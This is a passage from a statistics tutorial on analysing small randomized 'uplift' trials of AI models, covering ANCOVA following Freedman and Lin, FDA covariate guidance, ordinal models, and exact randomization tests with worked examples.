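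Freedman (2008), in *On regression adjustments in experiments with several treatments*, analyzed ANCOVA assuming only that treatment was randomized, without assuming that the regression model was correct. He found that the estimate is biased in small samples, that adjustment can make it less precise, and that the usual standard error can be wrong no matter how large the trial is.

Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev, the four imaginary participants from the first section, illustrate the bias. Suppose each person's pre-test score is exactly what they would score without the AI model (1, 2, 0 and 3). Over the six possible allocations, the unadjusted differences average 0.75, the true effect, but the ANCOVA estimates are 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which average 0.96. The bias arises because only Ana and Chloe gain from the AI model, so no single γ fits everyone.

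But the adjusted estimates still have a smaller root mean square error (0.87, against 1.03 for the unadjusted differences), and none has the wrong sign. So bias alone is not a good reason to avoid adjustment.

Loss of precision is a better objection to adjustment. If the AI model adds the same amount to everyone's score, Freedman's formulas give the factor of 1 − r² in large samples, without assuming that the regression model is correct. If the effect varies with the baseline, adjustment can reduce precision, and with three arms this can happen even when the arms are equal in size.

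The third problem also appears with three arms. In one of Freedman's examples, half the participants are in an arm that isn't part of the comparison of interest. The true variance of the estimate is 6/n, where n is now the total number of participants. The usual formula gives 8/n when the irrelevant arm has the same variance as the others, and 5/n when its variance is a quarter as large. The regression pools the variance of all three arms, so a third arm with low variance can make the comparison of the other two look more certain than it is. An uplift trial runs this risk if, for example, its three arms are two AI models and internet access alone.

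### Lin's reply

Lin accepted Freedman's framework and showed that in large samples the problems are minor or easy to fix. The loss of precision comes from forcing one slope on both arms. For example, each extra pre-test point might be worth a full point without the AI model but only 0.2 points with it, because the model helps weak participants catch up, and the model arm might be one point ahead on the pre-test.

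With equal arms, each arm's average is half a point from the overall average, so the right correction to the difference is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. ANCOVA uses a pooled slope of about 0.6, so it also subtracts about 0.6. It corrects the model arm too much and the control arm too little, and the two errors cancel. If three-quarters of the participants have the AI model, the control arm's average is 0.75 points from the overall average and the model arm's is 0.25 points away. The right correction is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, but the pooled slope drops to 0.4, so ANCOVA subtracts only 0.4.

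Lin's remedy is to give each arm its own slope by adding an interaction:

Yᵢ = α + γZᵢ + β(Xᵢ − X̄) + δZᵢ(Xᵢ − X̄) + εᵢ

Subtracting the overall average X̄ from each baseline score makes γ the average effect over everyone in the trial. Without that step, γ would be the effect on someone who scored 0 on the pre-test. In large samples, the estimate of γ is at least as precise as the unadjusted difference, even if the true relationship between baseline and outcome is far from linear.

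Lin simulated a deliberately difficult experiment with 1,000 people, in which the baseline was related much more strongly to the treatment effect than to the outcome. With 75% treated, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.093 without adjustment, 0.171 with ordinary ANCOVA and 0.081 with ANCOVA that included a treatment-by-baseline interaction. With equal arms, it was 0.053 without adjustment and 0.047 with either regression.

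Lin used the Huber–White "sandwich" estimator for the standard error. The usual formula assumes that errors have the same spread for everyone. The sandwich formula uses each participant's own squared error, so the spread can differ between arms or between strong and weak participants. Lin proved that in large samples the sandwich standard error is either right or too large, with or without the interaction.

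Freedman and Lin gave similar practical advice. Freedman wanted the plain averages reported before any regression estimates, with an explanation if they differed. Lin agreed that the unadjusted difference should come first, because readers can see that nobody searched through regressions to find it. But Lin also warned against relying on it alone. If randomization happened to put most of the strong participants in one arm, the unadjusted difference could mislead in that trial, even though it would be right on average over all possible randomizations.

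### What survives with 10 to 40 people per arm

Lin's guarantees are for large samples, and they require each arm to be much larger than the number of covariates. Lin checked the standard errors on data from a college experiment with 58 men in one group and 99 in the other, which is larger than many uplift trials. Across 250,000 simulated random assignments, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect between 94.4% and 95.1% of the time.

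Bias is still the smallest concern. Lin gives an approximation for it that is inversely proportional to the number of participants. With 10 people per arm, effects that vary between people with a standard deviation of one point, and a roughly normal pre-test, the approximate bias is at most 0.07 points, while the standard error would be around 0.5. If the two arms are the same size and everyone has the same effect, the bias is exactly zero at any sample size. The sharp null hypothesis meets the second condition because it sets everyone's effect to zero.

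Adjusting for baselines doesn't always improve precision, because estimating each slope adds noise. If the baselines are normally distributed, the noise from adjusting for k of them multiplies the variance of the estimated treatment effect by about 1 + k/(N − k − 3), where N is the total number of people. With 20 people, one baseline adds 6% to the variance and needs a correlation of at least 0.24 with the outcome to offset that. Five baselines add 42% and together have to explain at least 29% of the variance in the outcome. With 80 people, five baselines add only 7%. Treatment-by-baseline interactions double the number of slopes and gain little when the arms are equal in size, so a very small trial with equal arms is usually better off without them.

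Robust standard errors are the weakest part of the reply in trials this small. Lin warns that they can be much too small and can vary a lot from sample to sample, especially when a few people have unusual baselines. Even without covariates, the original sandwich formula understates the variance by 10% with 10 people per arm and by 2.5% with 40. Of the corrected versions available in statistical software, HC2 removes this error, while HC3 overstates the variance by 11% with 10 people per arm. Large-sample intervals add another error by multiplying the standard error by 1.96. With 20 people in total, normally distributed scores and a correct standard error, this produces false positives 6.6% of the time instead of 5%, so small trials should use the t distribution.

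This suggests that most uplift trials should use two equal arms, one or two baseline covariates chosen in advance, no interactions, and HC2 or HC3 standard errors with a t distribution. The p-value is then a decent approximation, though Lin's theorems don't guarantee this.

### What the FDA accepts in drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies can sell in the United States. Its guidance *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) is not binding, but it shows what a demanding regulator will accept.

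The primary analysis can be unadjusted, or it can adjust for covariates if the company specifies the whole procedure before anyone sees results by arm. The FDA recommends adjusting for the few covariates that should predict the outcome best and for any variable used to stratify the randomization. Leaving out the stratification variables usually makes the standard error too large, which wastes some of the benefit of stratifying.

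The FDA agrees with Lin that ANCOVA is a valid way to estimate the average effect even when the linear model is wrong. It accepts ordinary standard errors in two-arm trials with equal allocation and recommends considering robust ones in other trials. It also permits randomization tests with covariate adjustment. It wants companies to discuss their plans with it if they have many covariates relative to the sample size, as many uplift trials would.

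Non-linear regressions need more care, because adding a covariate can change the estimand. The FDA illustrates this with an imaginary drug and a biomarker that half of the patients have:

| Patients | Success with drug | Success with placebo | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the biomarker | 80.0% | 33.3% | 8.0 |
| Without the biomarker | 25.0% | 4.0% | 8.0 |
| Everyone | 52.5% | 18.7% | 4.8 |

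The odds ratio is 8.0 in both groups and 4.8 overall, although the groups are perfectly balanced and there is no sampling error. Statisticians call this non-collapsibility. A logistic regression that includes the biomarker estimates the conditional effect, 8.0, and one that leaves it out estimates the unconditional, or marginal, effect, 4.8. Both are valid, and the FDA expects companies to say in advance which one they want to estimate. ANCOVA avoids the problem because the conditional and marginal effects are the same in a linear regression without interactions, and also in one with interactions if the covariates are centered (*Joint Estimation of Marginal and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, 2026).

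For an uplift trial, the marginal effect is usually the more natural choice, because a decision about releasing an AI model concerns a whole group of users. Van Lancker and colleagues report the argument that conditional effects carry over better to other populations, which would help when participants are a convenience sample, but this requires the regression to be approximately correct. The conditional effect also changes when the regression includes another covariate that predicts the outcome, so two trials of the same AI model could report different odds ratios simply because one of them adjusted for a pre-test score.

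Analysts can adjust for covariates and still estimate a marginal effect by using standardization. They fit the regression, predict every participant's outcome both with and without the AI model, and compare the two averages. For yes/no outcomes, this gives the right answer in large samples even if the logistic regression is wrong.

### The proportional-odds model

The usual ordinal alternative to ANCOVA is the proportional-odds model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh popularized in 1980. On a rubric from 0 to 4 there are four thresholds to cross. The model describes the odds of crossing each one:

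log[P(Yᵢ ≥ j) / P(Yᵢ < j)] = θⱼ + λZᵢ + βXᵢ, for j = 1, 2, 3 and 4

The four θⱼ are the cut-points, one for each threshold. The data determine them, so nobody has to decide how far apart the levels are. If hardly anyone gets from 3 to 4, θ₄ is very low. The effect of the AI model, λ, is the same at every threshold, and exp(λ) is the common odds ratio. An odds ratio of 1.6 would turn a 50% chance of reaching any given level into 62%, and a 20% chance into 29%.

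Using one λ for all four thresholds assumes proportional odds. The invented trial of 100 people in the previous section badly violates this assumption, because the AI model raised the odds of reaching levels 1, 2 and 3 but lowered the odds of reaching level 4.

The software will fit the model anyway and return a common odds ratio of about 1.6, with a p-value of about 0.18, compared with 0.25 from a t-test on the means. When the odds ratios differ, the common odds ratio acts like a weighted average that gives the most weight to thresholds near the middle of the scores. The fitted model puts 18% of the model arm and 12% of the control arm at level 4, but the actual shares were 10% and 20%. Someone who cares only about trustworthy protocols would conclude from the fitted model that the model arm did better, when it did worse.

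A violation of the proportional-odds assumption is more likely to hide an effect or make the odds ratio a misleading summary than to cause a false positive. Under the sharp null, the true odds ratio between the arms is 1 at every threshold, so the assumption holds for the AI model's effect. Without covariates, the proportional-odds test is nearly the same as the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the arms using only the order of the scores.

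Ordinal regression can also be unreliable in small samples. With 10 people per arm, one baseline covariate and all five rubric levels in use, it estimates six parameters from 20 people. If everyone in the AI arm outscores everyone in the control arm, the estimated odds ratio is infinite and the usual standard error is meaningless. Formal tests of the proportional-odds assumption seldom detect a violation at this sample size, so passing one is only weak evidence that the assumption holds.

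The common odds ratio is also non-collapsible, so adjusting for a pre-test changes what it means. Standardization can convert the fitted model into average scores or shares at each level, but it does not correct a poor fit. In the invented trial, it would still give 18% and 12%. Fitting a separate logistic regression at each threshold and then standardizing avoids this problem. The FDA guidance mentions ordinal outcomes only briefly, but it cites adjusted methods for them that remain valid when the regression model is wrong.

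Freedman suspected that linear regression was safer than logistic regression for adjusting experimental data, even for yes/no outcomes. That seems right for a rubric total with many possible values. For a single mark from 0 to 4, the proportional-odds model has the advantage of not assuming distances between levels, but its single odds ratio should be reported alongside the four thresholds.

### Where a rubric score breaks ANCOVA

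A bounded score with only a few possible values cannot satisfy the textbook assumptions of ANCOVA, but most of the violations have little effect on the p-value if assignment was random and the arms are equal in size.

| Assumption | What happens with a score from 0 to 4 | Effect on the p-value in a small trial |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rise in a straight line with the baseline | The line flattens near 0 and 4 | Small; mostly a loss of precision |
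| The AI model has the same effect on everyone | People near 4 have little room to gain | None under the sharp null; can matter for the weak null with unequal arms |
| Errors have the same spread for everyone | Scores bunch together near the floor and ceiling | Small with equal arms; can matter for the weak null with unequal arms |
| Errors follow a bell curve | There are five possible values, often with many zeros | Serious if few people get off the floor |
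| Errors are independent | The scale has no bearing on this, but shared sites or sessions do | Serious at any size |

The bell-curve assumption is the one most likely to matter in an uplift trial, because hard tasks leave many people at 0. Suppose a trial has 10 people per arm, and only four of the 20 score above 0, all with the same score. If all four are in the model arm, a t-test gives p = 0.025. But if the AI model had changed nobody's score, random assignment would still have put all four in the same arm 8.7% of the time. The t-test result would be significant each time, so its false positive rate is 8.7%, when it should be 5%.

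The false positive rate does not rise or fall steadily with the number of people who score above 0. With three people above 0, the same t-test can never reach p < 0.05, and with five its false positive rate is 3.3%. Recruiting more people who score 0 does not help. With 40 people per arm and only four above 0, the rate is 11.6%. HC2 standard errors make no difference, because they are identical to the ordinary ones when the arms are equal in size and there are no covariates. The false positive rate depends on how many people score above 0, which researchers learn only after the trial.

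ANCOVA performs well on less extreme data. Ottoboni and colleagues simulated trials with 48 participants and whole-number scores that broke several of ANCOVA's assumptions. ANCOVA kept its false positive rate at 5% and detected effects about as often as randomization tests that used the same baseline. But the simulated scores had no hard floor or ceiling. Ottoboni and colleagues also cite a study of five-point scales in which the t-test and a rank test had similar error rates.

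The results were less clear in Ottoboni and colleagues' real example, a trial of two treatments for acid reflux. Patients recorded their symptoms on a discrete scale, and the weekly averages were heavily skewed. ANCOVA gave p-values of 0.035, 0.032 and 0.043 for three of the seven outcomes, while randomization tests with the same baselines gave values between 0.062 and 0.088. Ottoboni and colleagues read this as broad agreement because the same three outcomes stood out in both analyses, and they suggest using such a test as a robustness check on a trial's main results. But the outcome with p = 0.043 was the primary one, so a team that had committed to a threshold of 0.05 would have declared success with ANCOVA but not with the randomization test. Kelly and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, which none of these results would have met.

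## Running the randomization test step by step

A randomization test starts from the assignment rule, the procedure that decided who got the AI model. The rule determines which allocations of people to arms could have happened and how likely each one was. These allocations and their probabilities make up the reference set. Two trials with identical scores can have different p-values if their reference sets differ.

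### What each assignment rule allows

Suppose that 12 people take part in the vitamin C trial. Here are some ways to divide them between two arms:

| Assignment rule | How it works | Possible allocations | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | A fair coin for each person | 4,096 | 1/4,096 |
| Fixed arm sizes | Draw six of the 12 names | 924 | 1/924 |
| Truncated coin flips | Flip until one arm has six people, then fill the other | 924 | From 1/2,048 to 1/64 |
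| Stratified | Draw three of six novices and three of six experienced people | 400 | 1/400 |
| Blocks of four | Draw two from each four people in order of entry | 216 | 1/216 |
| Biased coin | Favor the smaller arm with probability 2/3 | 4,096 | From 1/354,294 to 1/729 |

*A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials* (Berger, Bour and colleagues, 2021) describes most of these rules and their weaknesses. Coin flips are impossible to predict, but with 12 people they produce two arms of six only 23% of the time. Blocks keep the arms balanced throughout the trial, but someone who knows the block size and the earlier assignments can work out some of the later ones.

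Truncated coin flips and fixed arm sizes allow the same 924 allocations but give them very different probabilities. With truncated coin flips, the first six people all get the model if the coin lands on the model's side six times in a row, which has a probability of 1/64. When six names are drawn from 12, that allocation has a probability of 1/924. The analyst therefore needs the probability of each possible allocation as well as the list of them.

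When coin flips assign people to arms, the arm sizes are random, and the analyst can choose whether to hold them fixed in the test. Branson and Bind (2017), in *Randomization-based Inference for Bernoulli-Trial Experiments and Implications for Observational Studies*, proved that the test remains valid if the analyst considers only allocations with the arm sizes that occurred, provided that they decide to do so in advance. With a fair coin, these allocations are equally likely, so the test is the same as for a trial that fixed its arm sizes in advance. If some people had a higher chance of getting the model than others, the analyst can redraw each person's assignment using that person's original probability and discard any draw with the wrong arm sizes.

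Minimization is more complicated. When someone joins the trial, a program looks at their characteristics and counts how many similar people each arm already has. Suppose the newcomer is a biologist at site 2. The model arm has five biologists and three people from site 2, which makes eight matches, and the other arm has three and four, which makes seven. The program then favors the arm without the model, perhaps with a probability of 0.8. Bugni, Canay and Shaikh (2017), in *Inference under Covariate-Adaptive Randomization*, write a general version of this rule as

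P(model) = 1/2 if the imbalance is zero, λ if the model arm is short, and 1 − λ if the other arm is short

where λ is at least 1/2. The probability of an allocation is the product of these probabilities over everyone in the trial. It depends on who joined and in what order, which is why minimization has no row in the table.

### Why free shuffling goes wrong

A permutation test shuffles the arm labels as if every order were equally likely. In a trial with fixed arm sizes and no strata, the assignment rule did make every order equally likely, so the permutation test is also a randomization test. Zhang and Zhao think people confuse the two because this case is usually the first example students see.

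Under other assignment rules, free shuffling can produce a false positive every time. Suppose a trial has 60 experienced people and 60 novices. The researchers want to learn more about experienced users, so they give the model to 40 experienced people and 20 novices, drawn at random. The model has no effect, and every experienced person scores 3 while every novice scores 1. The model arm will average 2.33 and the other arm 1.67, whoever is drawn. Shuffling all 120 labels freely would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 tries, so the permutation test would give p < 0.001. The randomization test instead redraws 40 experienced people and 20 novices, which produces the same gap every time, so it gives p = 1.

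If each stratum has the same split between arms, free shuffling usually errs in the other direction, making the observed difference look less unusual than it is, because it includes lopsided allocations that stratification ruled out.

Order of entry also matters, because people who sign up in the last week of recruitment may be more skilled than those who signed up in the first. Rosenberger (2020), in *Randomization Tests*, simulated trials of 50 people whose outcomes drifted steadily upward during enrollment. With truncated coin flips, a t-test had a false positive rate of 18% instead of 5%, because long runs of late entrants can end up in the same arm. With blocked assignment, the t-test had a false positive rate close to zero and detected a real effect 65% of the time. Randomization tests that followed the trial's actual assignment rule had a false positive rate of 5% under both methods,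 and with blocks they detected the effect 88% of the time.

Kaiser (2012), in *Dynamic randomization and a randomization model for clinical trials data*, describes a similar pattern for biased-coin rules. The ordinary test usually gives a larger p-value than the randomization test when people who join at about the same time tend to have similar outcomes, and it gives a smaller one in the less common case where their outcomes tend to differ. If order of entry is unrelated to outcomes, the two p-values are close.

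The worst errors come from shuffling something nobody randomized. In the Melbourne hospital trial, where only the order of the wards was random, Zhang and Zhao also shuffled the months in which patients were admitted. The p-value fell from 0.083 to 0.0000 after rounding. The same mistake can occur in an uplift trial that assigns whole sessions to an arm. If 12 people attend four sessions of three, and two of the sessions get the model, there are only six possible allocations, so no one-sided p-value can be below 1/6, or about 0.17. Shuffling the 12 people individually would wrongly treat 924 allocations as possible.

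### What clinical statisticians advise

The standard advice is to keep the outcomes as they are and rerun the trial's own randomization. *Re-randomization tests in clinical trials* (Proschan and Dodd, 2019) found this valid in a wide range of settings, including complicated adaptive rules, but also gives simple examples of its limitations.

Rosenberger, who argued at length for randomization tests with Uschner and Wang in 2019, insists that the test use the actual probability of each allocation. An analyst can usually arrange this by modifying the program that made the original assignments. Rosenberger also thinks there is "no point" in specifying a trial's randomization procedure in detail unless the analysis uses it, which is a stronger position than most. Berger and colleagues recommend the test as a supportive analysis alongside the usual one. *On the use of randomization tests following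 adaptive designs* (Galbete and Rosenberger, 2016) describes using it either to confirm a parametric analysis or as an analysis in its own right. In *Commentary on Randomization*, Wittes called the 2019 paper provocative and preferred a somewhat different approach.

If the trial used minimization, the analyst keeps everyone's scores, characteristics and order of entry fixed, and reruns the assignment program from the first person to the last. Kaiser argues that the order should stay fixed because nobody has a reasonable probability model for the other orders in which people might have joined.

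Following the allocation rule in the redraws matters most when the rule responds to results. Simon and Simon, in *Using randomization tests to preserve type I error*, simulated trials of 50 patients in which the program favored whichever treatment was doing better so far. With a time trend and no treatment effect, an ordinary rank test had a false positive rate of 20.5%. A randomization test that repeated the adaptive rule brought it down to 5.0%. Their proof also covers minimization if the program's choices are partly random. If the program always picks the arm that improves the balance, only the coin flips that settle exact ties can be redrawn, because the same people arriving in the same order otherwise get the same allocation every time.

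Simon and Simon's proof requires that earlier assignments not affect who joins later or how well they do. When Simon and Simon broke this condition in a simulation, the false positive rate rose only to 6.4%. An uplift trial could also break it, for example if early participants tell their friends what to expect.

### The algorithm

The test has five steps:

1. Keep every participant's score, baseline characteristics and place in the order of entry fixed.
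2. Calculate the statistic for the actual allocation, such as the difference in mean scores.
3. Redraw the whole allocation using the trial's assignment rule.
4. Recalculate the statistic with the same scores and the new arm labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and find how often the redrawn statistic is at least as large as the actual one.

In a small trial, the computer can go through every possible allocation instead of drawing them at random. If w is an allocation, P(w) is its probability and T(w) is the statistic it produces, then

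p = the sum of P(w) over every w for which T(w) ≥ T(actual)

Step 1 relies on the sharp null hypothesis, under which each participant would get the same score in either arm. The actual allocation is then one random draw from the allocation rule, so it has at most a 5% chance of being among the most extreme 5% of allocations. This holds for any sample size, score distribution or test statistic, which is why the test is called exact.

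The test can use any statistic fixed in advance, including the ANCOVA estimate, which requires refitting the regression for every draw. The choice of statistic affects which kinds of uplift the test is likely to detect, and a test of the weak null needs a studentized statistic. If each person has several scores, every draw assigns all of a person's scores to the same arm.

Here is a two-sided version with random draws:

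```
actual = statistic(scores, actual_arms)
hits = 0

repeat m times:
    new_arms = assign(participants, trial_rule)
    if abs(statistic(scores, new_arms)) >= abs(actual) - 0.000000001:
        hits = hits + 1

p = (hits + 1) / (m + 1)
```

The tiny number allows for rounding error. On a coarse rubric, many allocations produce exactly the same difference as the real one, but a computer may store it as 1.3333333333 in one case and 1.3333333334 in another. Without the allowance, the program may miss some ties and report a p-value that is too small.

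A few checks will catch most mistakes in the assignment function. Over many draws, each person should get the model about as often as the trial intended. The arms and strata should have sizes that the assignment rule permits, and the function should be able to produce the actual allocation. If it can't, either the code is wrong or the trial didn't follow its rule. If no one recorded the rule, the analyst has to guess how to redraw the assignments.

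### Twelve people, 924 splits

Suppose the researchers drew six of the 12 names at random and the scores were as follows:

- Without the model: 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 (total 7, average 1.17)
- With the model: 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 (total 15, average 2.5)

The difference in averages is 1.33 points. The 12 scores add up to 22, so the model arm's total determines the difference, and the analyst only has to count the splits in which this total is 15 or more.

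The count is short enough to do by hand. The model arm totals 15 or more when the other arm totals 7 or less. The other arm's lowest possible total is 6, from the 0, all four 1s and one of the four 2s, which can happen in four ways. It can total 7 in two ways with the 0, all four 1s and one of the two 3s, and in 4 × 6 = 24 ways with the 0, three of the four 1s and two of the four 2s. That makes 4 + 2 + 24 = 30 splits.

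The one-sided p-value is therefore 30/924, or 0.032. Another 30 splits favor the other arm by at least as much, so the two-sided p-value is 60/924, or 0.065.

Here is the upper half of the reference distribution. The lower half is its mirror image.

| Model arm's total | Difference in averages | Number of splits | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.67 | 4 | 0.004 |
| **15** | **1.33** | **26** | **0.032** |
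| 14 | 1.00 | 63 | 0.101 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 120 | 0.231 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 159 | 0.403 |
| 11 | 0 | 180 | 0.597 |

Now suppose the same 12 scores came from a stratified trial. The six novices scored 0, 1 and 1 without the model and 1, 2 and 2 with it. The six experienced people scored 1, 2 and 2 without it and 3, 3 and 4 with it. The draw assigned three people from each group to the model arm, so there were 400 possible allocations. The model arm's total was 15, the highest possible, and only three allocations produce it. The one-sided p-value is 3/400, or 0.0075, and the two-sided p-value is 0.015.

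Shuffling all 12 labels would give a p-value of 0.065, more than four times as large. An ANCOVA with a term for experience gives 0.003, but this is lower than any two-sided p-value the 400 allocations can produce with these scores.

### How ties separate the two analyses

For the unstratified trial, an ordinary t-test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.030, compared with 0.065 for the randomization test. At a threshold of 0.05, only the t-test result is significant.

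Small samples don't always produce a gap like this. Proschan's *Randomization Tests in the Context of Trial Disruptions* compared the two methods on a smoking trial that randomized 11 pairs of communities and measured the difference in quit rates within each pair. The randomization test gave p = 0.686 and the t-test gave 0.685. Quit rates can take many values, so few of the possible allocations would have produced exactly the same result.

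With the rubric scores, the 924 splits produce only 11 different totals. The actual total of 15 occurs in 26 splits, and the randomization test counts all 26 as at least as extreme as the actual result. The t-test uses a smooth curve, which in effect spreads the probability of exactly 15 over the range from 14.5 to 15.5 and counts only the part above 15.

A normal curve with the same mean and variance as the 924 totals shows how much this matters. Its two tails have a combined area of 0.038 when measured from 15 outward, which is close to the t-test's p-value, and 0.070 when measured from 14.5, which is close to the randomization test's. The half-point shift therefore accounts for most of the gap between the two p-values.

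If the graders had also used decimals, too small to change the order of different totals but enough to separate equal ones, the 26 tied splits would have a definite order. The one-sided p-value would be 5/924, or 0.005, if the actual split came first among them, and 0.032 if it came last. The average over the 26 possible positions would be 0.019, or 0.038 two-sided. The rubric is too coarse to show where the actual split would have come, so the randomization test treats it as last.

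### Attainable p-values

Ties also limit which p-values the trial could have produced. The possible two-sided p-values nearest to the result are 0.009, 0.065 and 0.201, with none in between. An analyst who rejects the sharp null only when p ≤ 0.05 would need a total of 16 for the model arm, or 6 if the model made people perform worse. Random assignment alone produces one of these totals less than 1% of the time. The test is valid but much stricter than the analyst intended, so it will miss real effects.

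These scores could not have met the 0.005 threshold that Kelly and colleagues recommend. Even if the six best protocols had all come from the model arm, the two-sided p-value would have been 8/924, or 0.009.

Very small trials have this problem even without ties. With three people per arm there are 20 splits, so the lowest two-sided p-value is 0.10. With five per arm it is 0.008, and with six it is 0.002. In a more extreme example, Proschan subtracts 10 from each of the 11 differences in the smoking trial, which is impossible for quit rates but makes the effect enormous. The t-test's p-value falls below one in a trillion, while the one-sided randomization p-value is 1/2,048, or 0.0005, the lowest that 11 random choices can produce however large the effect.

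Researchers can estimate the attainable p-values from pilot scores before the trial. If the gaps between them are wide, a finer rubric will narrow them. Adjusting the statistic for a pre-test will too, since two allocations with the same total will usually have different adjusted differences. After the trial, reporting the attainable values on either side of the result helps readers interpret it. A reader who sees "p = 0.065" may otherwise think the result only just missed 0.05, when the next lower possible value was 0.009.

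### The mid-p correction

The mid-p correction counts only half of the probability of getting exactly the actual result:

mid-p = P(T > actual) + ½ P(T = actual)

For the 12 people, the one-sided mid-p is (4 + 13)/924, or 0.018. The two-sided mid-p is 0.037, much closer to the t-test's 0.030 than the exact p-value was. Ties therefore account for about four-fifths of the gap between the two tests' p-values.

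The argument for mid-p is that ties make ordinary p-values too large on average. If the model has no effect, a one-sided p-value with no ties averages about 0.5 over all possible allocations. Ties raise this average, and mid-p brings it back to exactly 0.5.

However, mid-p no longer guarantees a false positive rate of at most 5%. An analyst who rejects the sharp null when the two-sided mid-p is at most 0.05 will reject it for any total of 15 or more, or 7 or less. Random assignment alone produces these totals 6.5% of the time. The t-test rejects for exactly the same totals, so its false positive rate with these scores is also 6.5%.

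The excess is modest, and mid-p is a reasonable way to see how much of a large p-value comes from coarse scoring. But researchers usually run a randomization test to get a p-value with a guarantee, so they should report the exact value first, with a clearly labeled mid-p value beside it. Switching to mid-p after seeing an exact p-value above 0.05 would mean choosing the method based on its result.

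An analyst can get a false positive rate of exactly 5% by drawing a random number to decide how much of the tied probability to count. But two analysts with the same data could then reach opposite conclusions, so this is a poor way to report a trial.

### Drawing allocations at random

Going through every possible allocation is feasible only for small trials, since a trial with 55 people per arm already has about 10³² of them. For larger trials, the analyst instead uses the assignment rule to draw a large number of allocations at random, which is known as Monte Carlo sampling. More probable allocations come up more often, so the draws don't need to be weighted by probability.

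Suppose that b of the m random allocations produce a statistic at least as large as the actual one. The obvious p-value is b/m, but it is slightly too small. It can even be zero, which is impossible for the full test because the actual allocation always counts. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that when there are no ties, rejecting the null hypothesis for b/m ≤ α has a false positive rate of

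(⌊mα⌋ + 1) / (m + 1)

where ⌊mα⌋ means mα rounded down. With 100 draws and a threshold of 0.05, the rate is 5.9%. With a threshold of 0.005, it is 1%, twice what it should be. With 1,000 draws it is 5.1% and 0.6%. The error matters more when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 draws each, where about 30 p-values would be exactly zero even if no gene had any effect.

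The solution is to add one to both numbers:

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

Under the sharp null, the actual allocation and the m random ones are m + 1 draws from the same rule, and each is equally likely to be the real one. The chance that the real one ranks among the top k is therefore at most k/(m + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) likewise adds the actual allocation to the list of draws, which makes the simple proportion correct. Analysts often use 999 or 9,999 draws because m + 1 is then a round number.

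The plus-one rule gives p-values that are slightly too large when there are few possible allocations, because some draws will repeat each other or the actual allocation. With five people per arm, 100 draws and no hits, it gives 0.0099, while the exact value is 0.0080. Phipson and Smyth's permp function, in the R package statmod, calculates the exact value when the allocations are equally likely. In a trial this small, though, going through all 252 splits is easier.

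### How many draws are enough

A Monte Carlo p-value changes a little each time the analyst runs the program. If the full test would give p, the standard error of the estimate from m draws is about

√(p(1 − p) / m)

| p-value from the full test | Standard error with 1,000 draws | Standard error with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0022 | 0.0007 |
| 0.032 | 0.0056 | 0.0018 |
| 0.065 | 0.0078 | 0.0025 |

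For the 12 people, the two-sided p-value would usually be between 0.050 and 0.080 with 1,000 draws and between 0.060 and 0.070 with 10,000. About one in 50 runs of 1,000 draws would give a p-value below 0.05. An analyst who kept trying new random seeds would eventually get a "significant" result, so the plan should fix the seed and the number of draws in advance.

The plus-one p-value is still valid with few draws, but the test is less likely to detect a real effect. Using few draws also makes the result harder to compare with ANCOVA, because a small difference between the two p-values could come from either the methods or simulation error.

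Rosenberger suggests choosing the number of draws so that the estimated p-value has a 99% chance of being within 10% of the true value. This requires 15,924 draws for a p-value of 0.04 and about 132,000 for a p-value of 0.005. With a simple statistic, 20,000 draws take seconds, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000.

The calculation can be slow if every draw requires running a minimization program and refitting an ordinal regression. *Number of Repetitions in Re-randomization Tests* (2021) proposes an adaptive procedure that needs fewer draws, and recommends preparing the computation before anyone unblinds the data. An uplift team can prepare by testing the whole program on made-up scores.

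### One-sided or two-sided

A one-sided test counts only allocations in which the model arm did surprisingly well, while a two-sided test also counts those in which it did surprisingly badly. A developer deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may care only about increases in performance, which favors a one-sided test. But models can also lower scores, for example by giving confident wrong advice, and most readers would want to know about that. A two-sided test is therefore the safer default, and a team that prefers a one-sided test should say so before the trial.

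The two tests must also both be one-sided or both be two-sided. In the example, the two-sided p-values are 0.030 for the t-test and 0.065 for the randomization test, and the one-sided p-values are 0.015 and 0.032. Comparing the t-test's two-sided 0.030 with the randomization test's one-sided 0.032 would wrongly suggest that the results agree closely.

With equal arms and fixed arm sizes, the reference distribution is symmetric, so the two-sided p-value is always double the one-sided one (unless the difference is zero). This may not hold with unequal arms. Suppose five of 20 people get the model, only four people score a point, and three of those four are in the model arm. The difference in averages is 0.53. Random assignment would put at least three of the four in the model arm 3.2% of the time. It could never produce a difference that large in the other direction, because the lowest possible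 difference is −0.27. Counting differences of at least 0.53 in either direction therefore gives a two-sided p-value of 0.032, while doubling the one-sided p-value gives 0.064. Analysts use both conventions, so the plan should specify one.

Kaiser points out that many minimization programs that aim for two people with the model to every one without it don't give everyone the same overall chance of getting the model. Someone who joins early may have a different chance from someone who joins late. The usual estimate of the effect is then biased, and the redrawn differences may not be centered on zero even if the model does nothing. If they aren't, comparing absolute differences can give a misleading two-sided p-value, and the analyst should first subtract the average of the redrawn differences. Kaiser advises avoiding such programs altogether, which for a small uplift trial usually means choosing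 equal arms.

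## Choosing a test statistic that fits the claim

A randomization test of the sharp null is valid with any statistic, even the highest score in the model arm. But the statistic determines which claims a small p-value can support beyond rejecting that null.

### What a rejection establishes

Rejecting the sharp null shows only that the AI model changed at least one person's score, for better or worse. Critics have long considered this too weak a claim to be worth testing. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* quotes the statisticians Jerzy Neyman, who called the sharp null "uninteresting and academic" in 1935, and Andrew Gelman, who wrote in 2011 that Fisher's exact test "almost never makes sense".

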